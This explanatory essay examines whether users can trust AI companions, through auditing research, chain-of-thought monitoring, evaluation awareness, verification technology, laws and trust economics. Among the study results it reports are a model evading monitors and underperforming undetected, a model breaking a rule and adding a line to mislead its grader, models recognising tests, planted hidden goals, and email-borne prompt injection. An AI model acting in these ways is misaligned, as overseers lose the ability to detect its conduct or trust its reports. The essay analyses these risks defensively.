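In AuditBench, white-box tools helped most on the models that were easiest to investigate. Among models with the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from examples. Among models with the stronger training, the tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on those that had learned from documents and 3.8 on those that had learned from examples.

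How the models learned probably explains much of this. When a model has been trained on documents describing its behaviour, a question about its goals may activate the related concepts. A model trained on examples has only learned to act in a certain way in certain situations. Three of the tools read activations while the model answered 50 general questions, which were unlikely to activate concepts related to the behaviour in a model trained on examples. The training that penalised confessions may have weakened the traces of the behaviour further.

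White-box tools also produce a lot of irrelevant output, which takes up an investigator's time. Altering a model's activations to push it towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the investigator then pursued those. As a result, even on the easiest models, the investigator's success rate was 11 percentage points lower than with chat alone.

The tools may have failed partly because of how Sheshadri and colleagues built them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better version of the honesty tool. In models trained on documents, an investigator found 83% to 91% of the planted behaviours with it, compared with 42% to 44% without it. So the original result is poor evidence against the method in general. But the new result covers only models trained on documents, which were already easier to audit.

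### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the user may never see it. A provider can have another model check this text for signs of misconduct. If the model had written, before giving the advice about Paul, that Ines was about to cancel and that Paul was encouraging her, that would be much better evidence than anything in the reply.

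A model can leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning. The models trained on simulated thumbs-ups usually described their harmful advice as good for the user. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight.

By September 2026, OpenAI had evidence that the method was getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has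 tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more technical document released with the model, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI had reasons not to be more alarmed. Most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text, so it thought evasion might be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misconduct.

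Some of the drop in that last comparison could have come from Astra revealing less, if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on the written reasoning. OpenAI's published summary doesn't show how much. The company concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought, which seems right, although white-box methods are not yet good enough to replace reading the chain of thought.

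### Models that recognise a test

Ines can learn about her companion from an audit only if the model behaves roughly the same way in the audit as it does with her. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

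Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit because they asked the models outright, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They also found that which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the answers, so an experiment that doesn't control for this partly measures recognition of a writing style. Their real conversations came from public collections of chat and coding sessions, which may not resemble months of talk with a companion.

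*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. It cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. The link may not be causal, since an obviously dangerous request is both easy to recognise as a test and easy to refuse. When other researchers altered the part of the activations that represents being tested, the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests changed, which is better evidence that recognition affects behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

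Models can also internally represent that they are being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. Using its activation descriptions, Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark. It found such signs in less than 1% of real conversations with Claude.

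In one Anthropic test for blackmail, the model receives information that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check directly whether the model believed this. Instead, they made test scenarios more realistic, and signs that the model recognized a test became less frequent, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected something real.

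Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though none of this shows that companions behave well in audits and badly with their users. Companions may be especially hard to test because an auditor's invented user has no shared history with the companion, while Ines has eight months of it.

Auditors can partly avoid this problem by replaying real conversations. In a method that Li and colleagues discuss, the auditor removes the model's last reply from a real conversation and has the model under investigation write a new one. With Ines's consent, an auditor could replay the conversation from the evening she complained about Paul, then repeat it with the premium subscription or the rival product edited out. Traces of the original model's style remain in the text, but nothing in the request has to look like a test. With white-box access, auditors can also suppress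 the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Almost all these success rates come from tests on behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into the model. Ines is more likely to encounter a behaviour that nobody intended, and it is unclear whether that would be easier or harder to find.

There are good reasons to think that a goal that arose naturally would be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted each behaviour with a small amount of extra training on one subject, which changes a small and readable part of the model. A goal that develops throughout training might be spread more widely. Each of their 14 behaviours can also be described in a sentence, because somebody had to write it down before planting it, but a natural goal may not match any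 phrase on an auditor's list. And if models trained to lie often don't believe the truth they deny, a detector that works on them may have learned to recognise something other than lying.

The argument for the opposite view is that models with natural faults have usually not been trained to hide them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess because some had confessed readily. A companion that learned to flatter people because flattery earned a thumbs-up has had no such training. Its habit shows in ordinary conversation, so chat alone works well for detecting it.

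Auditors have also found accidental faults in real models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The activation descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found such data. Sheshadri and colleagues found an accidental fault in their own benchmark. They checked about 11,000 transcripts for behaviour they had not planted, and in a fifth of the transcripts the model had added an imaginary user's reply to the end of its own. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

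In both cases, the fault was visible in the output, and the audit mainly explained it. A case closer to betrayal occurred during testing of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions ruled out macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its output did not mention a grader, but according to the activation descriptions, the line was meant to mislead one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers later used the same method during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find further cases of unspoken reasoning about a grader. These are the best examples of a white-box tool revealing a motive that nobody had planted. But researchers cannot check the motive itself, and the model was trying to get a good mark, not pursuing a long-term plan against a user.

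The benchmark results probably carry over quite well to habits that show in everyday replies, such as flattery or clinging. They are a poor guide to a naturally arising goal that depends on a rare condition, since researchers have few confirmed examples to compare with. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods best matches how difficult future models will be to examine, and similar caution seems right for the whole question.

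### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing should lower the probability of a hidden goal, and lower it more if the audit was likely to find one. Suppose that 1% of companions have a certain hidden behaviour and that auditors never report it in a companion that lacks it. The table shows the probability that a companion that passes the audit has the behaviour.

| Chance that the audit would have found the behaviour | Probability after a clean audit |
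|---|---|
| 95% (a habit that shows in ordinary replies) | 0.05% |
| 58% (the best tool's average in AuditBench) | 0.42% |
| 22% (the average for the hardest models in AuditBench) | 0.78% |
| 0% (the model recognises the audit and behaves well) | 1% |

The 95% is an invented figure for behaviour that chat alone reliably exposes. The 58% and 22% are too generous because they come from tests that allowed ten guesses. Real auditors also raise false alarms. If they wrongly failed one innocent companion in five, the 0.42% would rise to 0.53% because fewer innocent companions would pass.

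Repeating the audit helps less than one might hope, because some behaviours are easy to find and others almost never turn up. With ordinary chat, the investigator in AuditBench identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16. Averaged across behaviours, five audits would therefore all miss more often than if each had an independent 58% chance of success, in which case they would all miss about 1.3% of the time. Five more audits of the same kind would mostly find the easy behaviours again, so a different method or a check of the training data would add more.

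So a clean audit shows only that these auditors, with these tools and this much time, found no sign of the behaviours they looked for. If Ines worries that her companion flatters her or tries to keep her attached, a competent clean audit should largely reassure her. It should reassure her only slightly if she fears a loyalty that a rare subject would trigger. A clean result is almost no evidence against a companion that recognises audits and waits for them to end, although it would be somewhat stronger evidence if the auditor had replayed real conversations.

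Auditors could make their results easier to interpret by publishing how well they did on a mix of copies of the same model, some with planted behaviours and some left unaltered to reveal false alarms. Ines would learn more from being told that they found 12 of 20 planted behaviours and wrongly flagged two of 20 unaltered copies than from the word "clean".

Even a perfect audit of the model would miss much of what could turn a companion against its user. It would not cover a line the provider adds to the system prompt the following week, a wrong note about Paul in the companion's memory, or a fraudster's email. It would also help Ines only if the audited model were the one that answers her.

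## Who can vouch for a companion that its user cannot inspect?

Ines can't audit her companion's model, so she would have to rely on somebody else's report. That person could be honest and competent but still describe something other than the companion on her phone.

Suppose again that 1% of companions have a certain hidden behaviour, but only 0.05% of those that pass an audit do. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the version Ines uses differs so much from the audited one that the audit is no evidence about it. The probability that her companion has the behaviour is then 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 1%, or 0.24%, almost five times the auditor's figure. Even a perfect audit would only bring it down to 0.2%. She would gain more from proof that she is getting the audited version, which would bring it down to 0.05%.

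### From the audit report to the phone

The first weak point is the auditor's independence, because the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, is meant to limit this conflict of interest. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may carry out AI audits that check compliance with state law. The bill, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from auditing a company in which they have a financial interest or a system they helped to build. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who worked on the audited matter for the company in the previous 12 months.

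The company may still pay the auditor a reasonable fee. An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired the following month still has a reason to be lenient.

A useful report would also identify the version of the model tested, because a provider can change the model while keeping the product's name. A model is a large file of numbers, so the report would give the file's hash, a code that changes if any of the numbers do.

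Companion providers often use a model developed by another company. The developer could pass an audit, and the provider could then add a line to the system prompt telling the model to discourage cancellations. To catch this, an auditor would have to test the finished companion, including its prompt, memory and tools.

Updates can quickly make even that test outdated. An audit of GPT-4o from mid-April 2025, for example, would not have covered the update that made the model more flattering, which OpenAI released later that month and began withdrawing within days.

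Finally, the provider may use a different model for some messages. It might switch to a cheaper one at busy times, or compress the audited one by storing its numbers less precisely. It might also switch models to help the user. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked, because it thought the other model would handle distress better. If Ines's provider did the same, an audit of the model she had chosen would not apply to the conversations in which she was most upset.

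### What technology can prove

A provider can publish its system prompt, as Anthropic does for its Claude apps and xAI began doing for Grok in 2025. Outsiders can then look for a line about keeping customers and see what changes between versions. They can't tell from the published text whether it is complete or in use. Users can partly check this by getting the companion to recite its instructions. The companion may invent a single recital, but if many users separately obtain the same unpublished sentence, it is probably in the actual prompt.

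A harmless system prompt also doesn't prove that the model is trustworthy. Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views even though the system prompt that Simon Willison got it to reveal contained no instruction to do so.

Outsiders can test whether a companion runs the audited model by comparing the companion's answers with that model's. Suppose an auditor asks the audited model to name an animal 100 times, and it picks an otter 40 times. A tester then asks the live companion 100 times and gets 18 otters. If both were the same model with the same settings, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests. A real test would use many prompts and compare whole answers.

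*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a more sophisticated test of this kind to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. It found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. This shows that a model's name is a poor guarantee of what a customer gets, though the differences may come from compression or different software rather than cheating.

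The method is harder to use on a companion. A new system prompt would change how often the companion names an otter, as a new model would, so the tester couldn't tell which the provider had changed. The tester also needs the audited model for comparison, which a provider may refuse to share. A dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send only those to the audited model.

Hardware attestation, a chip's signed statement of which software it is running, could give more direct proof. It would work roughly like this:

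1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the provider's server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads, which can include the model and the system prompt.
3. Ines's phone sends the server a random number.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together, so the server can't reuse an old statement.
5. The phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the hash against the one in the audit report. If either is wrong, it refuses to send her message.

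Apple uses a similar scheme for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. It publishes the server software for inspection, and the phone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running a published version.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not whether that software is loyal to its user. If someone had made the model secretly loyal to someone else, the chip would still correctly confirm that Ines was getting that model. The hash is useful only if a competent auditor has examined the software it identifies. The hash also has to cover everything that shapes the reply, but Ines's memory notes and incoming mail change too often for anyone to audit them in advance.

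The server's owner may also be able to cheat. TEE.fail, an attack described in October 2025, extracted signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most fraudsters but not necessarily the provider or the company that hosts its servers. Attestation therefore protects better against careless substitution or a dishonest employee than against a determined provider.

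Ines could avoid the provider by running an open model, which anyone can download, on her own computer. A model with 8 billion numbers, stored at 4 bits each, takes about 4 gigabytes, which many laptops can handle. One with 70 billion takes about 35 gigabytes and needs more expensive equipment. She can check the file's hash, write the system prompt herself and disconnect the computer from the internet. Nobody can then update the model without her knowledge or read what she tells it.

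Running an open model at home ends the provider's influence on the companion, but it doesn't undo whatever training had already done to the model. AuditBench planted behaviours in models, and anyone with the same skills could do this to an open model and publish it as a friendly companion. A home model can also be sycophantic, and if Ines connects it to her mail, a fraudster's hidden instructions may work as well on it as on a hosted one. But thousands of people may be using an identical file, so evidence that one of them finds applies to every copy.

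For most people, running a model at home probably means losing too much quality and convenience. It makes most sense for someone who wants to talk about very private matters and doesn't need the companion to run errands.

### What the law required in December 2026

By December 2026, companion providers had legal duties in California, New York and the European Union, and other laws had passed but not yet taken effect. None of the laws in the table requires a companion or its provider to be loyal to the user.

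| Law | When it applies | Main requirements | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Disclosure that the companion is an AI, a self-harm protocol and protection for minors | Injured users |
| New York's companion law (Article 47) | In force | Regular reminders that the companion is not human, and a self-harm protocol | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | In force | No seriously harmful manipulation, and disclosure that the system is an AI | Public authorities |
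| New York S9051-B | January 2027 | No flattery, encouragement of secrecy or simulated relationships with minors | Attorney general |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027, with audits due from 2029 | Risk assessments, limits on companions' conduct towards minors, and child-safety audits | Public prosecutors and harmed children |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Yearly audits of how large developers manage catastrophic risks | Attorney general |
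| California AB 1405 | January 2029 | Registration and independence of auditors | State agency |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a provider to say that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could take it for a human. The provider must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps against sexual content. Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

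New York's law requires a notice telling users that the companion is not human. It must appear when an interaction starts, but this opening notice is required at most once a day. If the conversation continues, the notice must be repeated at least every three hours. AGORA's copy of the law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

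Ines's companion might fall under California's law but not New York's. California excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* excludes any system that is "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A provider that sold its product as an office assistant could argue that New York's law did not apply, even if many customers confided in it every night.

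These duties would do little to protect Ines in any case, because she already knows she is talking to an AI and the advice about Paul had nothing to do with self-harm. A provider could meet every requirement and still tune the companion to separate her from her friends.

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering her complaint. Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines for the banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

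Both bans apply only to practices that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Losing a good friend may qualify, but a hint that keeps someone chatting for another minute almost certainly doesn't. The ban on manipulation covers techniques that distort behaviour as well as those intended to, so an investigator need not always prove the provider's intent. But someone would still have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative, which is hard if training produced it by accident.

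The new laws for minors come much closer to listing disloyal acts. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. It requires reasonable measures to prevent a companion from discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively or encouraging the child to hide their use of it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also covers asking a child to spend money as if the relationship depended on it. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars features that encourage minors to keep secrets about the companion or isolate themselves.

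Both laws could help adults indirectly, because they push providers either to check users' ages or to apply the children's protections to everyone. But once a provider has established that Ines is an adult, neither law stops its companion from flattering her or telling her to keep secrets from Paul.

SB 1119 may also create a six-month gap in the requirement to remind minors to take breaks. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors without giving a separate date, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. The self-harm protocol stays in force throughout.

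### What the audit laws check

The audits in these laws are more like a company's yearly financial audit than a search for planted behaviours. Illinois requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. That framework concerns catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass even if its model gave Ines terrible advice about her friends.

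An earlier version of SB 243 required regular independent audits of companions, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law does not. SB 1119 brings them back for child safety. An operator needs an audit by January 2029, or before it first releases a companion if that is later, and another every two years.

The auditor must get all reasonably necessary documentation and report whether the operator has set up and followed suitable policies. The law does not expressly require the auditor to test the companion that children are using. Between scheduled audits, an update requires a new audit only if it is substantial and the operator's own risk assessment finds an increased risk to children. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in revenue need no audit, which probably exempts most dedicated companion apps.

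The public will also see little of what the auditors find. AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe the audit's limitations, including important gaps in access, which readers would need to know to judge the audit. But the report goes to the operator, which has to publish only a high-level summary of the results. Any full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential. Confidentiality may protect trade secrets and users' privacy, but a parent reading the summary may not learn what the auditor could not examine.

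### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has mostly relied on older laws about privacy, defective products and unfair business practices. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, develop characters and test for harm to children. Such orders do not accuse a company of breaking the law, but they can bring out internal documents that show whether a provider tuned its companion to keep people talking.

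Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025, after ordering it in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had not informed them adequately and had not checked their ages. These were serious failures towards people who were confiding in a companion, but the decision does not establish that Replika gave disloyal advice.

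In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from families in several US states over harm to their children. One was from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI companion. The companies did not disclose the terms. Settling may have been right for the families, who avoided years in court, but it meant that no trial tested whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths, or whether the chatbots' behavior came from the characters, the training or the companies' commercial aims.

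Kentucky's suit against Character.AI continues, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A trial in any of these cases could make public the kind of internal documents that users like Ines never see.

### Would a duty of loyalty help?

Some legal scholars want to require technology companies to be loyal to their users. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin proposed that companies that collect sensitive data and invite people's trust should have duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first within a relationship of trust. The duties Balkin proposed for online companies are narrower than a doctor's, because the companies could still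 make money from people's data, but they should not use it to betray those people.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They proposed forbidding companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The duty suits companions well because it covers design. A provider could breach it by rewarding its model for long conversations, even if it never sold or leaked anything Ines wrote.

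The best-known objection comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American company already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns more when users stay online, its directors would have to serve two groups whose interests conflict. A doctor may also be tempted to order an unnecessary test, but Khan and Pozen argue that the conflict is central to the business of a company that relies on targeted advertising. They also fear that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from changing how they make money.

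Balkin replies that companies already have to obey laws that cost their shareholders money. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors could pursue profit only within that limit. This seems a good answer to the legal objection, since environmental laws work the same way, but a weaker answer to the practical one. Managers would still see revenue every week, while harm to users might take months to appear, if anyone measured it. The conflict would be milder for a provider that charged a flat fee, but the provider would still have a reason to discourage cancellations.

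Such a duty could make betrayal easier to prove, depending on who was responsible. Today, someone in Ines's position would generally have to show that the provider deceived her or sold her a defective product, and that this caused her loss. In traditional fiduciary law, a trustee who profits from a conflict of interest often has to justify what he did, even if nobody can prove bad intent. Under a similar rule, the provider might have to justify its conduct once Ines had shown that it rewarded the model for keeping users online and that its companion tended to criticise friends who took up users' evenings.

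That would help much less with the other explanations for the advice about Paul. If a fraudster's email caused it, the question would be whether the provider had taken enough care over security. An accidental habit might count as disloyalty only once the provider knew about it and left it in place. And if one employee had secretly planted a loyalty, a court would have as much trouble finding it as the auditors did.

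"Best interests" is also a vague standard for personal advice, because a loyal friend might tell Ines to drop Paul too. New York's list is much more specific, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that some of the list's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which raises the question of where normal conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

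A ban on a particular act is easier to enforce than a general duty. One screenshot could show that a companion had told a child to buy it a gift to save their friendship. But providers can design around a list of banned acts, whereas a general duty could also cover tactics nobody had thought of when the law was written.

Either approach would benefit most from a duty to keep records. If providers had to keep every system prompt, the dates of every model change and the measures they used in training, an investigator could work out what had been running on the evening Ines complained about Paul. SB 1119 already requires operators to keep audit documents for as long as a companion is in use and for five years afterwards. Extending that rule to prompts, versions and training rewards would probably do more to help prove a provider's betrayal than the word "loyalty" alone.

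## How much should a user entrust to a companion that may be disloyal?

No audit or law can make Ines certain that her companion is loyal, so she has to decide what to entrust to it while she still has doubts. How sure she needs to be depends on what she could lose, so she can reasonably take a film recommendation from a companion she is 60% sure is loyal and still refuse to give her bank password to one she is 99% sure of.

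### When trust pays

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of social theory* (1990), treated placing trust as a bet. Let p be the probability that the companion is loyal, G what Ines gains from trusting it if it is, and L what she loses if it isn't, both compared with not trusting it at all. On average, trust brings her pG and costs her (1 − p)L. It pays when

pG > (1 − p)L, or, rearranged, p > L ÷ (L + G).

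Suppose that giving the companion full access to her inbox would save her time worth 10, and that a betrayal would do her harm worth 1,000. The threshold is 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or 99.0%. After 500 clean occasions, she was 98.8% sure of its loyalty, which is slightly too low. At that probability, the access would bring an average gain of 9.88 and an average loss of 12.

Suppose her mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, and she copies her mail to a drive that the companion can't reach. If this cuts L to 50, the threshold drops to 50 ÷ 60, or 83.3%, and she clears it easily, though she knows no more about the companion than before. In the earlier example, even an endless clean record could not have raised her confidence in the companion past 98.9%, so spending an afternoon on backups helps her more than years of good behaviour from the companion would.

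But this works only if nearly all of the loss would come from deletion, because a backup can't undo the harm from a letter that the companion forwarded to a stranger. If 400 of the 1,000 came from exposed secrets, backups would leave L at 400 or more and the threshold at 97.6% or higher. The possible loss also grows as a user confides more, so Ines may need to be surer of her companion after eight months than she did in the first week.

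The formula sets the threshold a little too high, because a disloyal companion may do useful work before it does any harm. If Ines gets the gain either way, the threshold with backups falls from 83.3% to 80%, while the threshold without them stays at about 99.0%. For someone who could never recover from the loss, the formula sets the threshold too low, because it treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10.

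### Why betrayal seems worse than bad luck

People often ask for better odds when another person could betray them than when only chance is involved. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) measured this in *Trust, risk and betrayal* with 145 participants in Boston. A player could take a safe $10 or risk it for a chance of $15, with $8 as the bad outcome. The researchers asked players how likely the good outcome would have to be before they took the risk. Because a player stood to gain $5 or lose $2, the gamble would break even on average if that probability were 2 ÷ 7, about 29%.

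| What decided the outcome | Average probability required |
|---|---|
| A lottery, with no second person | 37% |
| A lottery that also set a second person's pay | 32% |
| The second person, who earned $15 by sharing fairly or $22 by betraying | 54% |

Nine of the 31 second players (29%) chose to share fairly, so trusting them would have roughly broken even. By Coleman's formula, someone who stands to lose about $5.90 should take the bet only if the chance of a good outcome is at least 54%. For someone who stands to lose about $2.35, the threshold is 32%. Players therefore acted roughly as if betrayal itself cost them another $3.50. This caution can be expensive. If 45% of the second players had shared fairly, someone who insisted on 54% would have kept the $10 and turned down a bet worth $11.15 on average.

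Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their data can't separate a dislike of betrayal from a dislike of giving up control or having to judge a stranger. *What you don't know won't hurt you* addressed this by varying whether players could find out that their partner had betrayed them. The prospect of finding out made people substantially less willing to trust, even when the probability of betrayal stayed the same. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran similar experiments in six countries and again found people generally less willing to take a risk on a person than on chance.

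People vary widely around the average. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) had 56 students state the minimum odds they would accept from a partner and from a lottery. About 45% wanted better odds from the partner, 32% wanted better odds from the lottery, and 23% treated them alike. The average difference was only 4.1 percentage points, compared with 22 in the Boston experiment. Some students may have answered inconsistently, which would put people in both of the first two groups. The newer design also removed several rival explanations, so the Boston figure probably overstates the aversion to betrayal.

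### Is it a mistake to demand better odds?

A 2003 study by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff gives the best reason to think so. As Sunstein recounts in *Moral heuristics* (2005), participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying, while drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. Out of 10,000 such crashes, 200 drivers of the first car would die, compared with 101 of the second. More than two-thirds of participants still chose the first car. People who compared plain risks of 2% and 1.01% chose the lower one, so the participants had not simply misunderstood the numbers.

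Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks people are misapplying a sensible rule against rewarding betrayal. The rule works for babysitters and security guards, but an airbag is a product, and he says people should choose it if it lowers their total risk. In a reply printed with his article, Koehler and Gershoff argue that an airbag that kills someone can also leave the victim's family and friends deeply mistrustful of carmakers and safety agencies, and make people feel more vulnerable in general.

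Extra damage of this kind can justify a higher threshold, and a user can include it in L. If betrayal would also leave Ines unable to confide in anyone for a while, and she counts that harm as 20, L for the protected inbox rises from 50 to 70 and the threshold from 83.3% to 87.5%. A disloyal companion may also do more harm than a careless one, because random mistakes will mostly lose trivial emails, while a companion that serves a thief will look for the bank letter.

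The airbag choice is much harder to defend, because the car most people preferred would lead to almost twice as many deaths. *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports that people chose the safer product more often when they were deciding for someone else or saw the risks in a picture. To check whether fear is distorting her judgement, Ines could ask herself what access she would advise her sister to give, or draw 1,000 dots and colour in the 12 that stand for disloyal companions.

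Aversion to betrayal can also benefit other people. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found that groups with betrayal-averse members had more reciprocity and more profitable exchanges than groups without them. This may be because people betray less when they know it will hurt. The prospect of hurting a user may not deter a model, but a provider that expects to lose customers over a betrayal has a reason to prevent one.

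### Does the effect extend to machines?

The airbag study suggests that people can feel betrayed by a device that has no intentions. How betrayed they feel may depend on the job they have given it. Koehler and Gershoff also found, according to Aimone and colleagues, that people see treason by a military officer as a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor, because the officer has more of a duty to protect. By the same logic, betrayal by a companion sold as a caring friend should provoke a stronger reaction than betrayal by a calculator.

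Results from trust games seem to conflict on whether people trust machines more than humans. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo had people play with either a human or a machine that matched the probabilities of human choices. Participants trusted the humans less, even after the researchers accounted for participants' expectations and attitudes to unknown odds, which suggests that people mind betrayal by a machine less. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), by contrast, 73% of participants trusted their partner when a human made the partner's decision, but only 62% did when an AI made it.

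The two results are compatible. The machine in the first experiment behaved just like people, so participants had no reason to expect worse from it. In the second, participants rated the AI's trustworthiness and cooperation at 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.25 for humans. These lower expectations can explain why they trusted the AI less.

Neither game included anything like eight months of evening conversations. A companion can make a user feel betrayed, as the Replika user did over an invented affair. But nobody seems to have measured how much extra assurance people demand from a companion because of that feeling.

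### Precautions that limit the loss

Ines can lower L without knowing whether her companion is loyal or what might make it harmful. The table shows which explanations of harm each precaution addresses.

| Precaution | Guards best against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, such as calendar but not mail | An outsider's hidden instructions, and any hidden goal that needs the access | Bad advice in conversation |
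| Approvals enforced outside the model | Errors, lost instructions and injected commands | Requests that the user approves without reading |
| A spending limit set at the bank | Unwanted payments, whatever the cause | Small repeated payments, and purchases the user makes herself |
| Backups and delayed deletion | Errors, lost instructions and sabotage | Exposed secrets |
| Keeping some secrets to oneself | The provider's use of her data, and theft by an outsider | Harm from what the companion already knows |
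| Asking another person about large decisions | Flattery, commercial steering, planted loyalties and a goal of the machine's own | Small nudges that never look like a decision |

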